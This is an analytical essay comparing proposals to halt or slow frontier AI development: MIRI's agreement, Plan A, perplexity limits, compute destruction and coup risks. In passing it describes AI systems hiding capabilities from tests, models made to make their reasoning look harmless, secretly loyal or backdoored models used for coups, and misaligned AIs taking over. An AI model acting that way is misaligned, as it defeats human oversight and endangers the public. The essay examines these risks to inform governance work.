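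MIRI's research restrictions partly address the problem of cheaper training. The risk that the agreement collapses is harder for MIRI to address, because a halt of several decades would have to last longer than most arms control agreements have. Collapse is also a problem for Plan A, which lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. A race that restarted in 2038 would therefore be faster than one in 2028 unless governments could destroy the new chips.

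In the discussion of the scenario, a writer at the AI Futures Project said that "Plan S", a longer shutdown closer to MIRI's, might be even better than the project's own Plan A. Another participant suggested using the extra decades to make people more intelligent. The writer replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The two sides disagree largely about who should solve alignment. Plan A's supporters expect to need AI's help, while supporters of a long halt doubt that anyone could trust that help.

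### Total research transparency

Under Plan A, companies would also have to share their research. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency, and Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it would cover everything except the model weights. An evaluator at METR writes in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that to a first approximation, anyone could see whatever an AI company's own researchers can see and run any experiment they can run.

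| Open to everyone | Private |
|---|---|
| Training code and model designs | Model weights |
| Training methods and alignment techniques | Customers' data and conversations |
| Research results, such as how models improve with scale | A small amount of other sensitive information |

The weights would stay hidden even from the companies' own researchers. Outsiders could still fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, but could not copy it.

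Requiring companies to publish their research should weaken the motive to race because a discovery would no longer give its owner much of a lead. Suppose a company finds a method worth six months of progress, and its rivals need one month to adopt it after reading about it. The company could gain a six-month lead by keeping the method secret, but only about one month if it had to publish. Companies and countries that are behind would catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he thinks it is dangerous for a few chief executives or one president to control the best AI. Leaders would also have less reason to race out of fear that a rival had made a secret discovery.

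Open research would also make rules easier to write and enforce. Outside evaluators now have to know in advance what to ask. When METR's staff prepared a report on the risks at four leading companies, they had to link every question to a specific danger and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If the research were open, scientists could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Governments could also use broader rules, such as a ban on training a model to make its written reasoning look harmless, because researchers at rival companies would notice a breach and have good reason to report it.

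The evaluator admits that this would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A company that had spent billions on research would receive its competitors' discoveries in exchange, but the leading company would give up more than it gained, to the benefit of those behind it.

### Does publishing research speed everyone up?

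Publishing better algorithms helps everyone approach superintelligence, including secret projects. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion points out that Google freely published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic then built their success on it. He would do almost the opposite of Plan A, requiring security clearances for researchers on advanced AI and making it a serious crime for them to share what they knew. To reassure the American and Chinese governments, each country would always have officials and researchers in the other's laboratories.

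Plan A answers that secrecy between states drives secret programmes. If Washington hides its research, Beijing has to assume the worst and will invest more in its own. The critic accepts that this matters a great deal, but his plan mostly avoids the problem, since the two governments would see each other's work and hide it only from everyone else. The AI Futures Project's better argument against him is that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for outsiders to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. The writer who made this argument in reply to him is open to stricter limits if politicians support them and someone can reduce those harms.

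Another participant objected that if the two governments in the critic's plan discovered a way to run superintelligence on very few chips, each could do so in secret, and inspectors might never notice. The critic agreed that this would be terrible but thought it better than publishing the method. Both plans would work badly after such a discovery, since Plan A would spread it to everyone and the critic's plan would give it to the two states most able to use it.

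Plan A's slowdown of research on algorithms should make such a discovery less likely. One contributor to the scenario would instead limit chips tightly and let algorithms keep improving, though more slowly, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. This approach would be easier to combine with open research, because governments wouldn't be trying to slow progress on the same algorithms that they required companies to publish.

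### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A limit on capability also needs a unit of measurement. MIRI counts operations, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips, but the same number of operations produces a stronger model each year. Plan A would pause at the level of top human experts, which limits capability directly, but someone has to decide when a model has reached that level, and an AI that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

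*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed another measure, perplexity, on 22 November. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen before, with a lower score meaning better prediction.

In this small example, two models read the same sentence and predict the next three words. The table shows the probability each model gave to the word that actually came next.

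| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second word | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third word | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Perplexity | (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 | (2 × 2 × 2)^(1/3) = 2 |

Model A has a perplexity of 4, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

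According to Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's log-perplexity scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. In September he had warned that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

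Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but only after showing that they had enough safeguards for the next step. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should eventually surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

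### Anthropic's reply and other objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining. Developers then teach the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results.

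OpenAI's models show that capability can rise with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023, slightly below GPT-4's score, might therefore have stopped very little until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would slow OpenAI more today.

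Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best ones did overall. If the same held for leading companies, a year under the limit would still bring about six months of progress at the usual pace, with an uncertainty range of four to nine months. Ivanov isn't sure it does hold, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training. Kaplan fears such a shift because reinforcement learning brings alignment problems of its own.

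Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that difference looks like an improvement from GPT-3.5 to well past GPT-4. Measuring the loss per character instead would remove this problem.

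Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

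Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, also worry about an overhang, a buildup of unused progress. If companies keep finding better algorithms during a pause, they can apply them all at once when it ends, and a thief could use them sooner. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still support the perplexity proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary limit would provide time and companies could improve the standard later. Their case is convincing for perplexity as one limit among several, but as the only limit it would still allow the kind of training that produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

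### Outside assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders already have access to the companies' research. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

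This is much less than total research transparency, because only a few approved people see the research and the public sees only what they are allowed to publish. METR's earlier work shows the problems that restricted access can cause. In its first embedded exercise, a single employee tested a company's defences for three weeks and had to hide his progress from his manager. For several months while METR was preparing its risk report, only a small group of its staff could discuss all the evidence. When the group was allowed to talk to more people, those people raised many points it had not considered.

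A rival government would learn still less from an assessor's report. Chinese officials would have to trust an American organisation that the company had invited in, and they couldn't see what the company had removed. The METR evaluator still expects governments will probably have to settle for a system based on outside auditors, and is trying to develop one. Such auditors could also fill a gap in the perplexity proposal. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies allowed it, its staff could test both companies' models on the same text and check the training code for tricks.

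## What happens if an agreement breaks down

An agreement that fails after several years could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. The AI Futures Project's own analysis, which Friedman cites, gives Plan A roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A failed deal would still have delayed the race, but the race might restart under worse conditions because Plan A lets the world keep building chips while it slows development of the software that runs on them.

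### The dry tinder argument

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with structures made of dry tinder.

The deal would begin when AI is close to automating AI research, which is when an intelligence explosion could start. Governments would then hold back software while factories kept making chips. More chips speed up an intelligence explosion because a laboratory can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Inspectors would prevent this while the deal held, but if it collapsed, laboratories could start an intelligence explosion with far more compute than they had when the deal began.

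If the stock of chips doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large after five years. Forethought uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, 32 times as much compute would make it about 11 times faster.

| Years into the deal | Stock of chips | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
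|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 1 | 2 | 7 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months |
| 5 | 32 | 1 month |

In Plan A's scenario, the stock grows even faster, by about five times a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Forethought calculates that it would be 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. An explosion that would otherwise last a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Companies already spend enough to make rapid growth believable. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP.

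The one-day figure is probably too extreme. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some research takes time however many chips a laboratory has. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra chips don't shorten it. If a tenth of the year consists of such waiting, the explosion takes at least five weeks even with unlimited compute, which still gives governments very little time to respond.

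Unused algorithms would build up as well, because companies would publish new ones and the member governments would ban those they considered too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could apply all the banned methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival might finish in weeks, and so would have a reason to start first.

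### Why optimists should worry more

Forethought points out that the argument matters least to people who think the world is already doomed. If an intelligence explosion at its normal speed is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't add much risk. But suppose that, without a deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction would have been only 10%. A failed deal could then create a new danger.

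The table below compares a pessimist with an optimist. Both use the 48% estimate and treat every failure it counts as a full collapse. Apart from that estimate, the risks of catastrophe in the table are invented.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no deal | 90% | 10% |
| Risk if a deal lasts | 10% | 5% |
| Risk if a deal collapses | 99% | 50% |
| Overall risk with a deal | 53% | 27% |
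| Highest chance of collapse at which the deal is worth signing | 90% | 11% |

The overall risk is 0.52 × the risk if the deal lasts + 0.48 × the risk if it collapses. Signing cuts the risk from 90% to 53% for the pessimist but raises it from 10% to 27% for the optimist. To persuade the optimist, Plan A's supporters would have to show that the chance of collapse is much lower than 48%, or that the risk after a collapse is much lower than 50%.

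### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

To make a collapse less dangerous, the AI Futures Project proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), in which each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, MACD relies on the threat of disabling a rival's AI, but both countries would agree to design their data centres to be vulnerable.

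Daniel Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways the United States and China could put each other's chips out of use if a deal collapsed, and he recommends using both. Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips to need a code from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones perhaps in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either country could then send troops to take over the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before the troops reached them. Kokotajlo thinks seizing the sites is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

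Under Plan A, a breakdown is meant to return the United States and China to roughly where they were before the deal. Each would keep its original amount of compute in "cold storage", where its rival could not destroy it. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one, but the compute in cold storage is split 80% to 8%, or ten to one. If the destruction worked, the compute outside cold storage would be gone and the United States would regain its old advantage in chips. China would keep what it had learned from years of open research.

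### Whether a country would carry out the threat

Forethought argues that the fear of retaliation, which makes nuclear deterrence work, would undermine MACD. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, which would discourage it from enforcing the deal. China would also go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The Americans might already have copied their best models to safety.

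Destroying a violator's AI infrastructure would do more economic damage every year. Destroying data centres would achieve little if the country could quickly rebuild them, so chip factories and the robots that build factories would have to be vulnerable too. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying whole industries would be far greater.

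Kokotajlo replies that the economic cost should be high, because otherwise a country might destroy its rival's compute over a tariff. He wants governments to use the threat only against something they fear more than economic ruin, and to settle other disputes through ordinary diplomacy. But he accepts that a government might go ahead in the belief that its rivals won't carry out the threat. In his example, a new American president allows companies to start building superintelligence after some real progress on alignment. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so they let it happen. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be safer than the present course, because researchers would have had several extra years and outsiders would have read and criticised the companies' safety claims.

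That answer is reasonable for a danger that most experts think is small, but weaker for one they disagree about. Kokotajlo says he is most concerned that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would attack data centres when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible but also remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake.

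### False alarms, seizure and host countries

Unclear red lines are as much a problem for MACD as for MAIM. A critic who debated Kokotajlo about the AI Futures Project's plan compared the situation to learning of a nuclear attack from a panel of experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo's answer to late detection is total research transparency, with research data centres publishing their activity as it happens. This would help people notice a new training method quickly, but they could still disagree about whether it was dangerous enough to justify destroying anything.

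The same critic objected that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In its scenario, the American and Chinese leaders bargain and threaten each other by telephone until one gives way. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that research transparency and MACD would improve on the present situation even without one. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign because they would be accepting a definite threat to their economies to reduce a less certain one from AI, and because a rival could use its new power for unrelated reasons. For example, China might trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on AI than America's. By the same reasoning, Washington might trigger it to restore its ten-to-one advantage in compute.

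Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first. A nuclear power can hide submarines that will survive an attack, so it has time to check a warning. The owner of an exposed data centre would have to use it before an attack or lose it. If Washington believed that China was about to seize the American sites in Mongolia, it might start an intelligence explosion while it still could. China might also capture working chips if the staff failed to destroy them.

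Forethought warns that a delay of even a few days could be too long, because a country planning to cheat could disable its chips' shutdown system in advance and send troops to defend its data centres. It proposes banning a country's military from going near its own data centres, or even near the country that hosts them. A third leading AI power would complicate matters further. If Europe placed some data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could disable all of them alone, and China and Europe could cooperate against the United States.

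The countries hosting the data centres would have their own interests. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there. Zvi doubts this would be an especially hard problem if the money were good enough. Kokotajlo says other countries could host them, and that a country with no AI industry, such as Mongolia, might ask for a share of the data centres and a view of what happens inside. A host would also gain the power to seize or destroy the sites. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets that power and accepts that it could make the deal fail.

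### Limiting chips, algorithms or both

Governments could avoid much of this problem by never building the extra chips. Forethought tentatively favours stopping the construction of new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed after five years, AI would be more capable than when the deal began, but laboratories would have the original stock of chips instead of 32 times as many. Building more would take time, which other governments could use to respond.

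Some evidence suggests that limiting chips would also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this progress as depending on the compute available for experiments, so fewer chips mean slower discoveries. However, the model assumes that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, which is what an agreement would be guarding against. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements in training helped more when developers used more compute. It treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute will not work, which counts against Plan A.

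Kokotajlo calls the chip-limiting version reasonable and would be very happy with it, but he prefers the original for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because researchers' methods for controlling AI may not work on them. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't follow. If the readable design needs ten times as much compute, a country whose stock of chips is growing quickly will soon have enough to run it. With a fixed stock, using the readable design makes the work ten times slower.

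An agreement that limited only chips would help hidden projects, because algorithm research would continue and they could steal the results. As a partial solution, Forethought suggests tightening security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large systems or specialised hardware.

Forethought's best argument for limiting chips first is that governments could change their minds later. If new algorithms looked too dangerous, they could restrict software development and resume building chips, although this would take a while. A government that had spent ten years building data centres would find it much harder to tear them down. The argument isn't conclusive, because knowledge of any dangerous algorithm discovered in the meantime would be permanent. But neither side knows yet which approach is safer, and limiting chips first keeps more options open.

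The MIRI agreement would halt large training runs and research into better algorithms. A country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These rules would work for a country that left in an orderly way, but one that left in order to race would want to keep its chips, so the other members would have to be ready to use force.

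A halt also holds legal laboratories at a fixed level of capability, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake everyone else. Under Plan A, the declared laboratories can move faster if they suspect that a secret one is gaining on them. Legal laboratories could not do this under a halt, so inspectors would have to find the secret project in time.

### States that never join

MIRI concedes that an agreement only some countries join could make matters worse, because cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there could undercut their regulated competitors. Companies in member countries would then have a reason to lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay for monitoring every country outside the agreement.

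How serious a breakdown is depends on which countries stay out. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China has 8%, and everyone else has 12%. An agreement without the United States would leave most of that compute unrestricted. If both the United States and China joined, the outsiders together would have at most 12%. Assuming that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times slower, an explosion that would take a year with all the world's chips would take the outsiders more than four years, even if they pooled all of theirs. That would give the members a chance to respond, though they could not ignore the threat.

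MIRI wants members to stop outsiders from replacing or adding to those chips. This is possible because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory those chips need. Members would refuse to sell chips or manufacturing equipment to outsiders and would stop them from renting computing power. They would also ban their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping with prohibited research anywhere in the world.

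Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If one of them appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. MIRI compares this to the treatment of North Korea and Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A country with nuclear weapons might also treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

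Partial membership would slow more than just the cautious countries, because countries copy so much from one another. Kokotajlo argues that much of China's progress comes from American ideas, which it gets from public products, distillation and spying. He therefore thinks the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is for the United States to slow its own. He guesses that his proposed compute budget, with 20% for research, would slow American progress by 25–50%. A follower would eventually catch up with a leader that had stopped, as MIRI says, but Gan's model suggests that this would happen slowly, and the leader could use the time to negotiate.

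### The same dangers in a race

A fair test of an agreement compares its failures with what would happen in an unrestrained race. The table assumes, as the AI Futures Project's scenario does, that without an agreement AI labs would start an intelligence explosion in about 2030.

| | A deal collapses in the mid-2030s | An unrestrained race |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the explosion | Weeks if the chips survive, or roughly the original speed if MACD works | About a year |
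| Who could attempt it | Several countries and many companies | A few companies, mostly American |
| Time for alignment research beforehand | Several years, with AI's help | Whatever lead the front-runner is willing to use |
| What rivals know | Research published until the collapse | Public products, leaks and espionage |
| Risk of war | Attacks on sites designed to be vulnerable, mostly in third countries | Sabotage or strikes on data centres at home |

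The race has the advantage of fewer competitors and, if the extra chips survive, a slower intelligence explosion. The failed deal has the advantage of more time to prepare. If researchers had used the extra years to solve most of the alignment problem, a faster explosion might still be safer than a slow one in 2030. If they had learned little, the deal would have made the final stage faster without making anyone better able to control it.

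Chips would also pile up in a race if the intelligence explosion came later than the AI Futures Project expects. Another reader in the *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discussion thinks today's models learn new skills too slowly to cause an explosion soon, but bring in enough revenue to pay for an enormous build-up of chips. Someone might then make the missing discovery in 2035, with those chips already in place. The world would face the dry tinder problem without any agreement, and no government could switch off the chips.

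Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose would erode America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is more dangerous. Someone who thinks the race is fairly safe would weigh the drawbacks differently and would also have more to fear from the agreement collapsing.

The AI Futures Project has explored both paths in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI research became fully automated, with no agreement in place. Players usually built superintelligence within about a year, and misaligned AIs could then have taken over easily. National leaders often tried to stop after an alarming incident, but usually too late. In about ten other games, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan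 A, and the results were much better on average. The games reflect the assumptions of the people who run them, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agreements would succeed, but they do illustrate one way a deal could fail. In roughly two games, governments restricted compute without opening up research, and little alignment work got done. A new American administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

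## Who would hold power under each strategy

Even if an agreement holds, or a national project keeps its AI under control, a few people could gain power that nobody else can check. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would eventually decide what happens to the rest of the world. The project could share its power, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. The danger is greater the faster AI improves and the fewer people control it.

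### The Manhattan Trap

Many arguments for racing start from the fear that a rival will get this power first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply that this fear, if justified, is a reason not to race. They grant racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to improve very suddenly and be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

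On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

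This step is open to challenge because a government needs less conviction to start a project than to attack a nuclear power. An American president who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being decisive might well fund a project to build it, while a Chinese leader who agreed with that estimate might still not risk a war. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but didn't. Sabotage short of war is easier to imagine.

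Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions behind racing make it more dangerous. An AI that could overpower every foreign army could overpower its owner too. It would also have to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and rapid improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because a country might pull ahead gradually if export controls kept its rivals short of chips. Katzke and Futerman think the rivals would anticipate this and steal the research or intervene.

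The last danger is to the winner's own political system. People who controlled an AI stronger than any foreign army would also be stronger than their own country's army, police and courts. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) warns that the usual limits on executive power would become "merely advisory". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "snap coup", in which an engineer or a hacker plants a backdoor in the AI and uses it to take power.

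An AI that refused illegal orders would reduce this danger. Katzke and Futerman agree that a superintelligence would need such principles, but they doubt that a country racing in secret would have time to work them out. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, because nobody else has a comparable AI to resist with.

 

### Whether a rival's victory would be worse

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are:

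| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 2 | 1 |

In Katzke and Futerman's model, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. In Gan's model, racing is better whatever the rival does. The main difference is the value of winning alone, which Gan puts above mutual restraint (3.2 against 2.5) and Katzke and Futerman put far below it (2 against 10).

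*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause out of self-interest if their leaders think losing control would be bad enough, and both race if their leaders worry less. In between, the countries may pause only if they trust each other, or the leading country may pause while the other tries to overtake it. Racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level and the winner takes everything, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could make a pause more stable.

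The strongest reply to Katzke and Futerman is that losing to a rival could be worse than the dangers of winning. In their own example, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead, because building carries the smaller risk.

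The reply is stronger if the rival is authoritarian. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. An American project would at least start under elections and independent courts, and anyone trying to seize power would have to overcome them.

But the example leaves out the danger to American democracy. If a project that kept control of its AI had a 15% chance of ending in dictatorship at home, and leaders considered this equally bad, the total risk of building would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 24%. Holding back would then be safer even without an agreement. Even if leaders ignored that danger, holding back would be safer under an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. The reply is therefore a good argument against stopping alone,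 but a much weaker one against a verified agreement.

### Ruling without anyone's cooperation

Dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could remove this dependence. In one scenario, a government replaces soldiers with robots during a military crisis. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots follow it. If workers go on strike in protest, AI can do their jobs.

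Executives could also seize power. A chief executive might order the AI systems that do a company's AI research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including one that the army later buys. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

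Solving alignment would not prevent an AI-enabled coup, because an AI that reliably does what its user intends would be just as useful to someone planning one. However, the coup scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and some also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily.

A single national project would make such a coup easier. Outside auditors would know less than the project's own staff about how to hide a secret loyalty in a model, and no rival company would have equally capable AI to check the project's models. If the army and the civil service both bought from the project, one hidden flaw could affect both. The project would also have no competitors pushing it to sell its best models to the public.

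Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because competing companies limit one another's power without relying on promises, while officials could later remove any checks and balances they wrote into a single project. Forethought's later design for an allied laboratory partly addresses this problem by dividing the key to the model weights among the founding countries.

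### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to check the training data and code for secret loyalties. It also wants different teams to control different stages of development, and developers to record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can tell if someone has changed it. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

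If a government does centralise development, Forethought would rather it worked with companies than nationalised them. It says legislators, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, and several companies should be able to sell access to its models. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also proposes expiry dates for any authority that people give to AI, oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and public AI infrastructure that doesn't depend on private companies.

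A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought hopes some, such as contract terms the developer enforces through software, would survive because no one person could cancel them. The safeguards also have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, would need much more outside oversight before it could safely run such a project.

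### A cartel of two

Advance monitoring would prevent one country from taking all the power, but it might let two countries control the world's AI together. The MIRI agreement's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. Other powerful states could join, but Scher and colleagues want to require the consent of only a few so that the council can change the rules quickly. The two governments would run the agreement's controls and sanctions, possibly for decades.

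The American and Chinese governments could act as a cartel, limiting supply and keeping out competitors while citing safety. Other countries might find it hard to tell whether a refusal to sell them chips was a precaution or a way to protect an advantage.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away, the agreement would give governments power over researchers long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

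### How much governments could see

Under Plan A, governments would have access to the data centres that run most of the world's AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this falls well short of a surveillance state. He expects the rules to move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of industries to the 95th in how heavily it is regulated, with little effect on anyone else. He also points out that AI companies already read some private conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT. Plan A calls for consumer AI services that keep no record of what users type.

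A critic of the plan replies that this promise of privacy would cover very little. He says the plan would limit fully private services to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while allowing the equivalent of 100 billion without that protection. If both limits were reached, only about a millionth of the computing power would have full privacy. He also notes that the plan has elaborate ways to stop countries from leaving the deal but none to make them respect privacy. A specialist who advised the US government on chip controls spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses of AI while keeping all other uses private, and concluded that there was probably none.

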